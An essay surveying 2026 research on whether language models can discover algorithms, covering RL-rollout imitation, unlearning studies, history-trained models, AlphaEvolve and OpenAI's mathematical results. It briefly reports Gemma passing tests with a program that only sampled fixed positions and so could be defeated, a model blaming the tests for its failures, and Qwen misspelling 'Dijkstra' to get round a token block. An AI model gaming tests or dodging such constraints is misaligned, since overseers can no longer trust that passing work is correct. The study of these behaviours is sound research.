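A November 2026 experiment suggests that imitation can work about as well as reinforcement learning, despite rejection fine-tuning's poor results. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps and saved every attempt it made. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate those attempts in order, right and wrong alike, with no reward. On four benchmarks, the imitator's scores stayed within about one percentage point of the original run's, on average, throughout training.

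The copy didn't need to train on the whole record. On logic puzzles in which some characters always lie, the untrained model scored 71.9 points below the trained one, and repeatedly imitating attempts from a single late step reduced the gap to 0.9 points. The order of the attempts mattered, as one would expect when a model learns by imitation. When Sheng and colleagues trained the copy on the record in reverse order, its score on MATH500 rose from 57 to 70 per cent within 100 updates, then fell back to 57 as it copied earlier and earlier attempts.

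So a model can quickly learn by imitation what reinforcement learning has found, but imitation can't produce the better attempts in the first place. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' result for the model that copied DeepSeek-R1, and is close to Chaubard's claim that a model trained by imitation ends up with the procedures in its traces. But reinforcement learning can extend what imitation has to teach. If reward leads one model to a faster sort even occasionally, and further training makes that sort reliable, that model's traces could then teach the sort to any number of others.

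### Whether a shortened procedure is a new algorithm

The shortcuts in the rewriting experiment meet part of the standard for a different procedure, since they are steps that the training traces never contain. They came from a reward for the final answer alone, so reward can lead a model to take some steps that its traces lacked.

The same kind of compression would shorten a bubble sort trace, though, without changing the algorithm. A macro could write each pass through the list as one line, which would cut the trace for eight numbers from 28 lines to 7. The network would still have to work out where every number ends up, and expanding the lines into comparisons would give bubble sort again.

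A model can sort eight numbers in eight parallel rounds if it compares all the separate pairs of neighbours at once, then the pairs in between, and keeps alternating. This is odd–even transposition sort, a known algorithm that suits machines with many processors. It makes 4 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 28 comparisons, as many as bubble sort.

Mergesort makes fewer comparisons than bubble sort. Once two halves of a list are sorted, comparing their first numbers identifies the smallest number overall, without checking it against the rest. Bundling bubble sort's steps together cannot remove the extra comparisons, because those steps are the ones mergesort avoids. To discover mergesort, a model has to combine operations in a way that makes some of the old steps unnecessary.

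Of the language model experiments here, Manufactoria comes closest to algorithm discovery. The model had to work out which pullers to connect using only test results. But the reward depended only on whether the program was correct, so an inefficient factory scored as well as an efficient one. The rewriting experiment did penalize length, but its hardest problems required saving only four steps. To get from bubble sort to mergesort on a list of a thousand numbers, a model would have to save about 490,000 comparisons, and it would need a reward that increased with each improvement along the way.

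## Whether language models can recover algorithms removed from them

The text used to train large language models describes mergesort and radix sort many times, so writing either one only requires recall. To test whether a model could discover a known algorithm, an experimenter can remove it from a trained model or train a new model on text that doesn't contain it.

### Training a model to forget

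In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed algorithms from language models, a process researchers call unlearning. The latest version of their study covers 20 algorithms, from Euclid's method for finding the highest common factor to Strassen's for multiplying matrices, but no sorting algorithms. They used Gemma-4-12B, which has 12 billion parameters, and two four-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3: Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. They removed each algorithm from a separate copy of each model.

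The first stage trains the model to say it doesn't know the algorithm. The researchers take questions such as "What is the time complexity of Dijkstra's algorithm?", replace the name with a random string, and let the original model answer. Because the string is unfamiliar, the model tends to reply that it doesn't know. The researchers then put the real name back and train the model on about 3,000 of these exchanges. Without this stage, nearly every answer would reveal the algorithm and score zero, so GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

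The second stage is reinforcement learning on 40 to 60 questions. Some name the algorithm and ask what it does, while others describe a problem and ask how to solve it. Another language model judges the answers, and an answer gets a point only if it is readable, reveals nothing about the algorithm and contains no garbled version of its name. The researchers start each answer with the words "Okay, I remember it", so that the model can't get the point just by learning to open with a refusal. They also keep training it on about 20,000 of the original model's answers to unrelated questions, to preserve its other abilities.

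To test whether the model can recover the algorithm, the researchers give it a programming problem and ask for a new method that meets a stated limit on running time. The model can run code and has up to 20 rounds. When a submission fails, a second instance of the same model explains what went wrong without giving the solution. A program passes if it gets every test right in little more time than a reference implementation needs. The model gets 128 trials with no hint, 128 with a general hint and 128 with step-by-step instructions.

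Zhao and colleagues also read every program that passed. One task was to find the item that makes up more than half of a list, using almost no memory. Gemma submitted a program that checked up to 64 positions chosen by a fixed formula. It passed the tests, but someone who knew the formula could build a list that makes it fail, so the researchers didn't count it.

### What came back

The table shows how many of the 20 algorithms each model produced at least once without hints:

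| Model | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 19 | 10 (50%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 17 | 6 (30%) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20 | 11 (55%) |

No model recovered the remaining nine, so Gemma's eleven include everything that either Qwen model recovered.

Zero successes in 128 trials puts the true success rate below about 1 in 43, with 95 per cent confidence, so rare successes are still possible. The model that learned Manufactoria's language initially got fewer than one program in 10,000 right.

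Some of the zero scores are unrelated to unlearning. Neither Qwen model produced Strassen's algorithm without a hint even before unlearning, so their later failures on it are not evidence about invention. Before unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Instruct passed the Dijkstra task in only 2.3 per cent of trials without a hint but in 89.8 per cent with a general hint, so it surely knew the algorithm. The request for a brand-new method may have steered it away from using it.

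Before unlearning, hints made little difference on average to Qwen3-4B-Thinking's performance, and sometimes made it worse. On Bellman–Ford, a shortest-path algorithm, its success rate fell from 86.7 per cent with no hint to 59.4 per cent with full instructions. Zhao and colleagues think that the model recalls the algorithm when given no hint, but misreads some steps when following a description.

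In the first version of the study, which covered ten algorithms, the same model's average success rate after unlearning rose from 21.8 per cent with no hint to 48.5 per cent with a general hint and 80.9 per cent with full instructions. This is decent evidence that unlearning blocked something, since a model that could still recall the algorithms freely would not have needed the hints.

The averages combine widely different results. In that first version, the Thinking model recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 22.7 per cent of trials without a hint and 98.4 per cent with full instructions. It never produced a working version of Strassen's algorithm, even with every formula written out.

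Multiplying two matrices by splitting each into quarters ordinarily takes eight smaller multiplications. Strassen found a way to do it with seven and some extra additions. Applied through ten levels of splitting to matrices with 1,024 rows, his method takes 282 million multiplications of single numbers instead of 1,074 million. But splitting alone saves no multiplications, and a scheme with seven products gives wrong answers until all seven are right and correctly combined, so there is no partial version that a reward could reinforce. Mergesort is easier in this respect because, once a model can merge, every split saves comparisons.

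### More feedback, or more attempts

Feedback on failed programs raised the success rate but did not add to the set of algorithms recovered. With 128 trials, each algorithm that Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered appeared in the first round of at least one trial, before the model had received any feedback. Extra trials were more likely than extra rounds of revision to produce a new algorithm. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a trial's opening idea largely determines its outcome, and that later rounds mostly refine that idea.

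The first version reports an average success rate of 9.5 per cent without explanations of what had gone wrong, 21.8 per cent with the model's own explanations, and 34.8 per cent with those of a much stronger model. The model recovered the same five algorithms with its own explanations as it did without explanations. With the stronger model's explanations, it also recovered a sixth, in 2 of 128 trials. Without explanations, the model's answers grew shorter from round to round, and it sometimes attributed its failures to the tests.

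Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding speed directly. In the first version, they took cases in which the unlearned Thinking model had never succeeded and trained it further on the test problem itself. A correct program received a reward of 1/T, where T was its running time, and a wrong one received nothing. On a text-search problem without hints, the model's programs were correct before and after training, and their average time fell from 2.12 to 1.80 seconds. They report no recovery of the target, the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm. On Strassen's algorithm with full instructions, the model wrote no correct programs before training and succeeded on five of eight versions of the problem afterward, but the instructions already contained the idea it would otherwise have had to invent.

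### One trial that succeeded and one that failed

Two trials with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after it had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm, show what recovery can look like. The problem is to find the shortest route from one point to every other point in a network whose links have lengths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which the model still knew, repeatedly checks every link until no route gets shorter. Dijkstra's algorithm repeatedly picks the nearest point it hasn't finished with and checks whether going through that point shortens the routes to its neighbours. On a thousand points with every possible link, Bellman–Ford may make about a billion link checks, while Dijkstra's makes about a million and takes another half a million steps to pick points.

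In the successful trial, the model first wrote that the request was flawed. Its first submission treated all links as equally long and failed. Its second was Bellman–Ford, which ran out of time. In the fourth round it proposed scanning the unfinished points for the nearest one at each step, and the resulting program passed.

This looks a lot like what Chaubard said could not happen. The model had a slow procedure, a time limit ruled it out, and the model switched to a faster one. But it had two advantages that an inventor would lack. The problem statement gave a target running time, which implied that a faster method existed. The model also retained Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the points. Its loop is almost the same as that of Dijkstra's algorithm, except that Prim's picks the next point by the length of a single link and Dijkstra's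 by the total distance from the start.

In the failed trial, the model came close to recovering the removed algorithm. In round 10 it mentioned handling the points in order of their current distance, but rejected the idea because "that's for Prim's algorithm". It submitted Bellman–Ford again and was still submitting it in round 20, when it raised the possibility that the time limit was a mistake.

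The unlearning itself may have caused that dismissal. On questions about shortest routes, the judge gave no reward to answers that suggested adapting Prim's algorithm or using a queue that always returns the smallest item. It also gave none for presenting the core of Dijkstra's algorithm as a new derivation, even without naming it. So the training discouraged working the algorithm out as well as remembering it.

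### Blocking the name

A separate experiment prevented the models from writing algorithm names, without changing their parameters. Zhao and colleagues collected answers from each model, found every algorithm name in them, and set the probability of each name's first token to zero. They had to repeat this because the models switched to alternatives. When Qwen could no longer write "Dijkstra" in the usual way, it wrote "Dijsktra", and after that "DJikstra". For that problem, they eventually blocked 42 tokens, including the beginnings of other algorithms' names.

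These are the success rates without hints, in per cent:

| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, names allowed | Names blocked | Gemma-4-12B, names allowed | Names blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman | 100 | 100 | 94.5 | 62.5 |
| Dijkstra | 100 | 93.0 | 52.3 | 49.2 |
| Stoer–Wagner | 69.5 | 0 | 93.0 | 0 |
| Pollard's rho | 75.0 | 0 | 88.3 | 0 |
| Strassen | 0 | 0 | 60.9 | 0.8 |
| Average of all 20 | 80.7 | 57.9 | 80.3 | 48.9 |

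Huffman's algorithm builds a code with short codewords for common symbols by repeatedly joining the two rarest items. This algorithm and Dijkstra's each apply one rule repeatedly, and Qwen could write that rule without naming the algorithm. Stoer–Wagner finds the links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two, and Pollard's rho finds factors of a number. Both are more intricate, and both disappeared from Qwen's answers when their names did. On the network problem, Qwen's first submission only looked for the single point whose links had the smallest total weight.

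The parameters hadn't changed, so the knowledge was presumably still in them. For the harder algorithms, the models seem to need the name to retrieve the rest of the algorithm. The blocked tokens also appear in ordinary words, so blocking them made the models somewhat worse in general. Across the four models tested this way, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points on a programming benchmark and 6.0 points on competition mathematics. Those losses are too small to explain a fall from 93 per cent to zero.

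Both failures and successes in the unlearning results are therefore harder to interpret. A model can fail completely on an algorithm that is still stored in its parameters, and it can reproduce one from memory without naming it.

### How to read a recovery rate of one half

Leftover knowledge would make the models look more inventive than they are. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning after the fact can't guarantee the removal of all knowledge of an algorithm. In the first version's tests, Qwen3-4B-Thinking seemed to forget every algorithm completely except Dijkstra's, which it still revealed in 1.6 per cent of its answers. Dijkstra's was also the subject of the successful trial above. To reduce any leftover knowledge, the researchers distilled the unlearned Thinking model, which means they trained another model on its outputs. The resulting model could still recover the same algorithms.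 This is somewhat reassuring, although distillation can pass on whatever the unlearned model still reveals.

Damage from unlearning has the opposite effect. In the first version, the Thinking model's average score fell from 55.2 to 50.3 per cent on a programming benchmark and from 81.3 to 77.0 per cent on competition mathematics. These general losses are modest, but the damage around the target algorithm is probably worse, given what the judge penalised, and no general benchmark would detect it. Each result also comes from a single unlearning run, so it is unclear how much another run would differ.

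Nobody has measured either error, so the recovery of 10 algorithms out of 20 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the model could have invented. The individual cases are more useful than the total because they suggest that a small model can sometimes make a short step from algorithms it still knows to one it can't easily recall, if told what running time to aim for.

These results provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The unlearning experiment only tested models with up to 12 billion parameters, and even modestly larger models behaved differently when Zhao and colleagues blocked names. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B still produced Strassen's algorithm in 37.5 and 43.8 per cent of 32 trials, while the smaller models had almost entirely failed. These larger models had not undergone unlearning, so better recall may fully explain the difference.

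### Models that stop at a date

A cleaner test is to use a model that never read about the algorithm. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to behave as if it lived in the past doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events. Several groups have instead trained models from scratch on old texts.

The best known language model trained on historical text is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduced TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduced models trained on Polish from before 1918, and it also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

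For Chaubard's two examples, the choice of cutoff matters a great deal, since card sorting is much older than mergesort:

| Model | Cutoff | Card sorting (1887) | IBM's card-merging machine (1937) | Mergesort (1945) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | Before cutoff | After | After |
| talkie | End of 1930 | Before cutoff | After | After |
| Ranke-4B, latest | 1946 | Before cutoff | Before cutoff | Before cutoff |

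A model with a 1930 cutoff could therefore give a fair test of mergesort but not of radix sort. Talkie's training text includes patents and scientific journals, so it may well describe Hollerith's machines. It could even include the 1930 article in which Knuth found the earliest mention of sorting cards from the last digit. With Ranke-4B's latest cutoff, a test of mergesort would be doubtful too, although von Neumann's program was still only a manuscript then.

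So far, these projects have not tested whether their models can invent anything. Levine and colleagues gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and calculated how improbable the text was under the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were less probable, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s. TypewriterLM was tested similarly. *Chronologic* (2026) scored talkie and several modern models on how well they represent the past, and talkie's base model came first when scoring used the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Levine and colleagues ask whether such a model could arrive at things invented after its cutoff, such as Sikorsky's helicopter or Turing's theoretical computing machine, but they report no attempt to test this.

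Their closest experiment was in programming. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example Python functions and 100 attempts at each problem in a standard set. The models solved some of the problems, even though their training data contained almost nothing about digital computers. But every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For instance, given a function that shifts each letter five places forward in the alphabet, talkie wrote the inverse function by changing a plus to a minus. Models trained on the modern web did far better, and the models trained on older text improved only slowly with more training.

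A mergesort program needs much more than that, so if talkie failed to write one, its weakness at programming would be enough to explain the failure. Poor scans of its training texts also hold talkie back. In controlled comparisons, models trained on machine-read old texts gained only 30 per cent as much from training as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine-read texts raised this to 70 per cent.

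A success would also need checking. Talkie knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, so some later text got through the filtering. The conversational version had further exposure to the present because Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it. Researchers testing for invention would have to use the base model and first search its training text for any description of the algorithm.

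## New algorithms from models trained on the known ones

An algorithm that nobody knew when a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. New discoveries can therefore test the broader idea that a model trained on known procedures produces only those procedures, without the risk of leakage that affects tests on old algorithms. They can't test Chaubard's two examples, mergesort and radix sort, because people have known both for decades.

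### A loop that edits programs

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is the best documented system of this kind. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The system then picks an earlier program from a database and shows it to a version of Gemini, along with other good programs and their scores. Gemini proposes an edit. The system runs the edited program, scores it, adds it to the database if it does well, and then repeats the process.

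Gemini's parameters stay fixed throughout, but the database stores earlier proposals, so each new one can start from the best of them.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Reducing the number of multiplications needed to multiply matrices is also the problem the small models failed to solve after unlearning. The ordinary method for 4 × 4 matrices takes 64. Strassen's method, applied twice, takes 7 × 7 = 49, and nobody had improved on that for complex numbers since 1969.

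AlphaDev's sorting routines handle a fixed number of items, but a matrix multiplication scheme can be applied recursively to smaller blocks, so removing one multiplication from it slows the growth in total multiplications as matrices get larger. For matrices with 1,024 rows, five levels of the new scheme take 255 million multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's.

A pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how close such a scheme is to being correct. AlphaEvolve instead treated a scheme as a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights used to combine matrix entries before each multiplication and to combine the products afterwards. A program can then measure how far the scheme is from true matrix multiplication and reduce the error by gradient descent. Gemini edited this program, for instance how it chose its starting values and adjusted them, rather than writing the 48 products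 directly. AlphaEvolve kept the edits that led to exact schemes with fewer products.

This matters for the coverage argument because Gemini might have had a negligible chance of writing those 48 products directly, but it only had to write a better search program.

### Multiplying in fewer than n log n steps

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The next day, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson picked out several in a blog post, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). He explains that two of them broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s by computing the Fourier transform and multiplying integers in fewer than n log n steps.

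In integer multiplication, n is the number of binary digits. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen came close to n log n steps in 1971 and conjectured that it was achievable. Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed this half a century later in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, and most specialists thought it could not be improved. The new algorithm takes about n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, where κ is 2^−182 in OpenAI's preprint, or about 1.6 × 10^−55.

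For a κ this small to halve the number of steps, even ignoring constant factors, the logarithm of the numbers' length would need about 10^54 digits. No computer will ever hold numbers that long. Yet Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls the improvement "gobsmackingly enormous". The gains of the previous fifty years were all smaller than a factor of log log n, and any fixed power of log n, however small, eventually outgrows log log n.

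Multiplication depends on the Fourier transform because of a detour that avoids most of the digit products. At school one multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, adds up the products that belong in the same column, and carries. vitalik.eth.limo's *What AI math is like* (2026) works through this example:

```
1234 × 5678
column sums      5   16   34   60   61   52   32
after carrying   7    0    0    6    6    5    2
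```

For instance, the 34 is 1×7 + 2×6 + 3×5. Multiplying two four-digit numbers this way takes 16 digit products, and multiplying two numbers with a million digits each takes a trillion.

We can avoid them by treating the digits as coefficients, so that 1234 becomes the polynomial x³ + 2x² + 3x + 4. At any x, the value of the product is the product of the two polynomials' values. At x = 1 the two polynomials equal 10 and 26, and the column sums add up to 260. Values at seven points are enough to recover all seven column sums. The Fourier transform calculates the values at specially chosen points, and its inverse recovers the coefficients from the values. Nearly all the computation is then in the transforms.

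### How one computes a transform with less work

The Walsh–Hadamard transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, uses only addition and subtraction. It takes numbers in pairs and replaces each pair with its sum and its difference, first within neighbouring pairs, then across them:

```
start            3   1   4   2
within pairs     4   2   6   2
across pairs    10   4  -2   0
```

Four numbers take two rounds of four operations. In general, N numbers take log₂ N rounds of N operations, or N log₂ N in total. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, works in similar rounds but also uses multiplications.

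According to vitalik.eth.limo, the multiplication algorithm saves a small amount of work by turning Fourier transforms into large batches of Walsh transforms. It chooses a list length that is a product of different primes. For a list of 15 values, it places each value in a 3 by 5 grid using the remainders when its position is divided by 3 and by 5. Transforming every row and then every column gives the transform of the whole list.

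An older technique, Rader's algorithm, breaks each of these short transforms into steps on pairs. The usual method finishes one direction of the grid before starting the next. The new algorithm performs steps in different directions at the same time, and k simultaneous steps on pairs amount to a Walsh transform on 2^k numbers. It can then use a method that computes huge batches of Walsh transforms slightly faster than working round by round.

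On 24 November, OpenAI released a second, much larger improvement to the Fourier transform. The best number of operations is about N times the square root of log N, as *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) outlines. The proof counts operations in a linear circuit, where each step multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results.

The faster method again starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, written as a series of operators that each multiply by plus or minus one. A simpler problem, finding the product of 100 signs from only the number of minus signs, shows where a square root can come from. The product is +1 if that number is even and −1 if it is odd. A polynomial that gives the correct product for every number from 0 to 100 must have degree 100.

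But if the 100 signs are random, the number of minuses is between 40 and 60 about 96 per cent of the time. A polynomial of degree 20 can match the alternating pattern at those 21 values. With 10,000 signs, the corresponding range is 4,900 to 5,100, so a degree of 200 is enough, which is only ten times higher for a hundred times as many signs.

OpenAI's construction has the same outline but is far more elaborate. It processes many inputs together and shifts their signs so that a polynomial of low degree gives the exact result in almost every position. The degree grows as the square root of the number of operators. The exceptions are predictable, and the method corrects them by interpolation, working out a polynomial from its values elsewhere. Most of the rest of the 41-page preprint deals with evaluating the polynomial efficiently and extending the method from the Walsh–Hadamard transform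 to the other transforms.

For a million samples, log₂ N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. So the new method could be at most four or five times faster, and its unknown constant factors may well cancel that gain. Maier expects medical scanners and audio software to keep using the FFT.

### Old floors and their small print

The preprint also proves that any linear circuit for the Fourier transform needs at least some constant times N√(log N) operations. Earlier lower bounds were higher but came with restrictions. In 1973, Jacques Morgenstern proved that N log N operations are necessary if no constant in the circuit is larger than one in absolute value. His theorem still holds, so the new circuits must use larger constants to get below his bound, as radix sort reads digits to get below the bound for comparison sorting.

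Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, contrasts the Fourier transform with sorting, for which n log n "provably is" the best possible. That is true of comparison sorts, and mergesort already comes within about 5 per cent of the theoretical minimum number of comparisons for a thousand numbers. Comparison sorting therefore leaves a model little room to discover a much better algorithm.

There was more room for improvement on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the numbers, then for each one moves two pointers inwards from the ends of the list to find a pair that completes the sum. This takes about n² steps. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists an AI result from October that takes n^1.9992 steps and a later one that takes n^1.962.

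### Linear programming without counting digits

Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity, such as a factory's profit, when every limit on the choices is a linear inequality, such as a maximum number of machine hours. Since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, researchers have known how to solve such problems in polynomial time. But the method's number of arithmetic operations grows with the number of bits needed to write the problem down, as Huiberts points out in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. If the factory measures its hours to more decimal places, the method may need more steps, and each step may take longer.

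OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November, answering what Huiberts calls one of the two big open questions in optimisation. The number of steps in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on the number of variables and inequalities. Similarly, the number of comparisons in mergesort doesn't depend on how long the numbers are, whereas the number of passes in radix sort does.

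The other answer, released the same day, disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which rules out one kind of algorithm. The inequalities of a linear program enclose a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and the traditional simplex method walks along the edges from corner to corner. The conjecture held that a reasonably short walk always exists between any two corners. But on some shapes, even the shortest walk between certain corners takes more steps than any polynomial allows, so the new algorithm can't be a simplex method that only visits corners.

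The practical effect is small here too. Huiberts, who works on the simplex method, says the smallest such shape has dimension 10^(10^19). Real software also changes the limits slightly as it runs, and she and her colleagues had already shown that this can keep the method's running time polynomial.

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) adds a third result for optimisation, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best strategy in certain two-player games of chance with no hidden information. Kalai led an online collaboration on the Hirsch problem in 2010 that didn't settle it.

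### What a proof checker has confirmed

Lean is a program that checks a proof line by line, down to its axioms. A Lean proof leaves people to check only that the definitions and the final statement say what they should. The autumn's results differ in how much of them has such a proof:

| Problem | Best before | First AI result | Later result | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer multiplication | n log n | n(log n)^(1−2^−182) | n(log n)^0.997 | None known on 20 October |
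| Fourier transform | n log n | n(log n)^(1−10^−13) | About n√(log n) | Yes, for the later result |
| Matrix multiplication | n^2.371177 | n^2.25 | No smaller exponent possible | Partial |
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | n^1.962 | Yes, for the later result |
| Linear programming | Depends on number of bits | Strongly polynomial | | Unclear |

The disproof of the Hirsch conjecture has a Lean certificate, which convinced Huiberts before she had looked at the argument. OpenAI's October preprint gave the faster method for multiplying matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a November preprint that shows that 9/4 is the best possible exponent.

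For the Fourier transform, OpenAI formalised both the faster method and the lower bound. The blogger Ikesan rebuilt the formal proof on a home computer in about four hours and found no gaps. When Ikesan changed the statement to claim an exponent of 1/3 instead of 1/2, the checker rejected it. The definitions are short enough for a specialist to read, and they count only additions of weighted values. So the proof shows that a circuit of this size exists, but it doesn't provide a program to run.

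The multiplication algorithm is the least certain one in the table. Harvey, one of the few people who understand the details of the 2021 algorithm, tried to read OpenAI's paper and gave up. He instead questioned Claude about it for two weeks and concluded that the bound was plausible and had the right form. He wrote that a formal proof would greatly increase his confidence.

### The race to raise κ

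Within days of the October release, other people were improving κ, the amount by which the exponent of the logarithm falls below one:

| Date | κ for multiplication | κ for the Fourier transform |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 1.6 × 10^−55 | 10^−13 |
| 9 October | | 0.00075 |
| 11 October | 0.00152 | 0.00102 |
| 12 October | 0.00160 | |
| Later | 0.00300 | Just under 0.5 (24 November) |

Much of the work on multiplication was done in a public code repository. Each entry assumes that OpenAI's overall framework is correct and improves some part of it, so an error in the framework would invalidate them all. Big O Speedrun lists the multiplication figure of 11 October as checked by people and that of 12 October as only claimed. The Fourier figure of 11 October has a Lean proof.

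The contributions' titles suggest what they involved. *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors* (Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı, 2026) cites an early record that its contributor called "hill-climbed", meaning found by making small changes and keeping those that help. Much later, *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)* (1337isnot1337) combined two existing tricks to add about 0.00004 to the previous entry.

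There is little good documentation of how much the contributors' AI agents did. 新智元's *全球直播！Astra狂破整数乘法纪录，AI蜂群24小时击穿CS圣杯* (2026) describes people running dozens of coding agents at once, and credits a human contributor with the geometric idea that restarted stalled progress. But it is a news story written in an excited tone, so it is weak evidence for how to divide the credit between people and agents.

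The race gave every proposal a numerical score, counted small gains, and let each contributor start from the last record, which is everything the critics of "never" ask for. The resulting improvements raised κ for multiplication by a factor of about 10^52. But the latest version would halve the number of steps only for numbers so long that the logarithm of their length has 101 digits.

The Fourier column shows the limits of tuning. Five days of small changes improved the Fourier method considerably, but brought κ only to about 0.001. The November preprint used polynomials instead and brought it to almost 0.5.

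### Old parts and new ones

On the middle view, a model can recombine what it knows but can't invent a new kind of operation. The multiplication algorithm looks mostly like recombination. Harvey says it builds directly on the algorithm he published with Joris van der Hoeven, which reduced multiplication to Fourier transforms in many dimensions. The grid of remainders and Rader's algorithm are also old. The new parts are the alignment of steps from different directions and the faster batches of Walsh transforms.

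Specialists first reacted quite differently to another October result, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns how well any fast algorithm can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. It is a statement about algorithms, not an algorithm, but proving it required constructing a suitable code, meaning a scheme for encoding information. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote to Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which was neither of the two codes she named as familiar. This was her impression on the first evening, and she found the paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it, so a closer reading may show that the code derives from earlier ones.

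The November Fourier result is somewhere in between. It uses a technique long known in complexity theory, which replaces complicated functions with low-degree polynomials that are correct almost everywhere, but nobody had used it to beat the FFT by more than a small margin. The result's lower bound relies on a geometric theory of what Maier calls tensor "prices". OpenAI developed that theory in a companion paper and also used it for matrix multiplication.

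These results are consistent with the strictest version of the middle view, in which a fixed interface limits what a system can find. The multiplication algorithm runs on the same theoretical machines as its predecessors, and the Fourier circuits add and multiply by constants, as the FFT does. The results do count against the weaker version, in which models can rearrange familiar methods but not find a qualitatively different one. The small models that Sun and colleagues trained almost never found such a method on their transformative problems, but replacing the FFT's rounds with a polynomial that is right almost everywhere is hard to describe as a rearrangement of familiar methods.

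### How far the evidence reaches

OpenAI has published the proofs but little about how its model found them. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company attributes the Hirsch result to an unnamed internal model. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the work took, what it asked the model to do, or how much its researchers steered the model.

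Because of those omissions, the results provide little evidence for or against the coverage argument. The 372 results are the successes, and without the number of attempts, nobody can tell whether the model had a reasonable chance of finding each one or needed an enormous search. Outsiders also can't separate the contribution of imitation from those of reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The results do show that some combination of the three can produce a previously unknown algorithm.

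AlphaEvolve is less impressive but easier to interpret. Its language model's parameters stay fixed during the search, yet the model contributed to a previously unknown algorithm, given enough attempts and a way to score them. This counts against a broad reading of Chaubard's "however long it thinks". The scoring is essential because without it there would be no basis for choosing one edit over another.

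Gemini and OpenAI's model were trained on a large part of what people have written about mathematics and programming, so neither case resembles a model trained only on bubble sort traces. The multiplication algorithm required Rader's method and the 2021 algorithm, and the Fourier result required the theory of polynomials. Bubble sort traces contain nothing comparable to any of these.

Every result in the table is therefore compatible with Chaubard's narrow claim, which is about poor training data. But the results show that models trained on human work are not confined to the algorithms in it. The relevant evidence on the narrow claim is still the small experiments in which the researchers chose everything the network saw.
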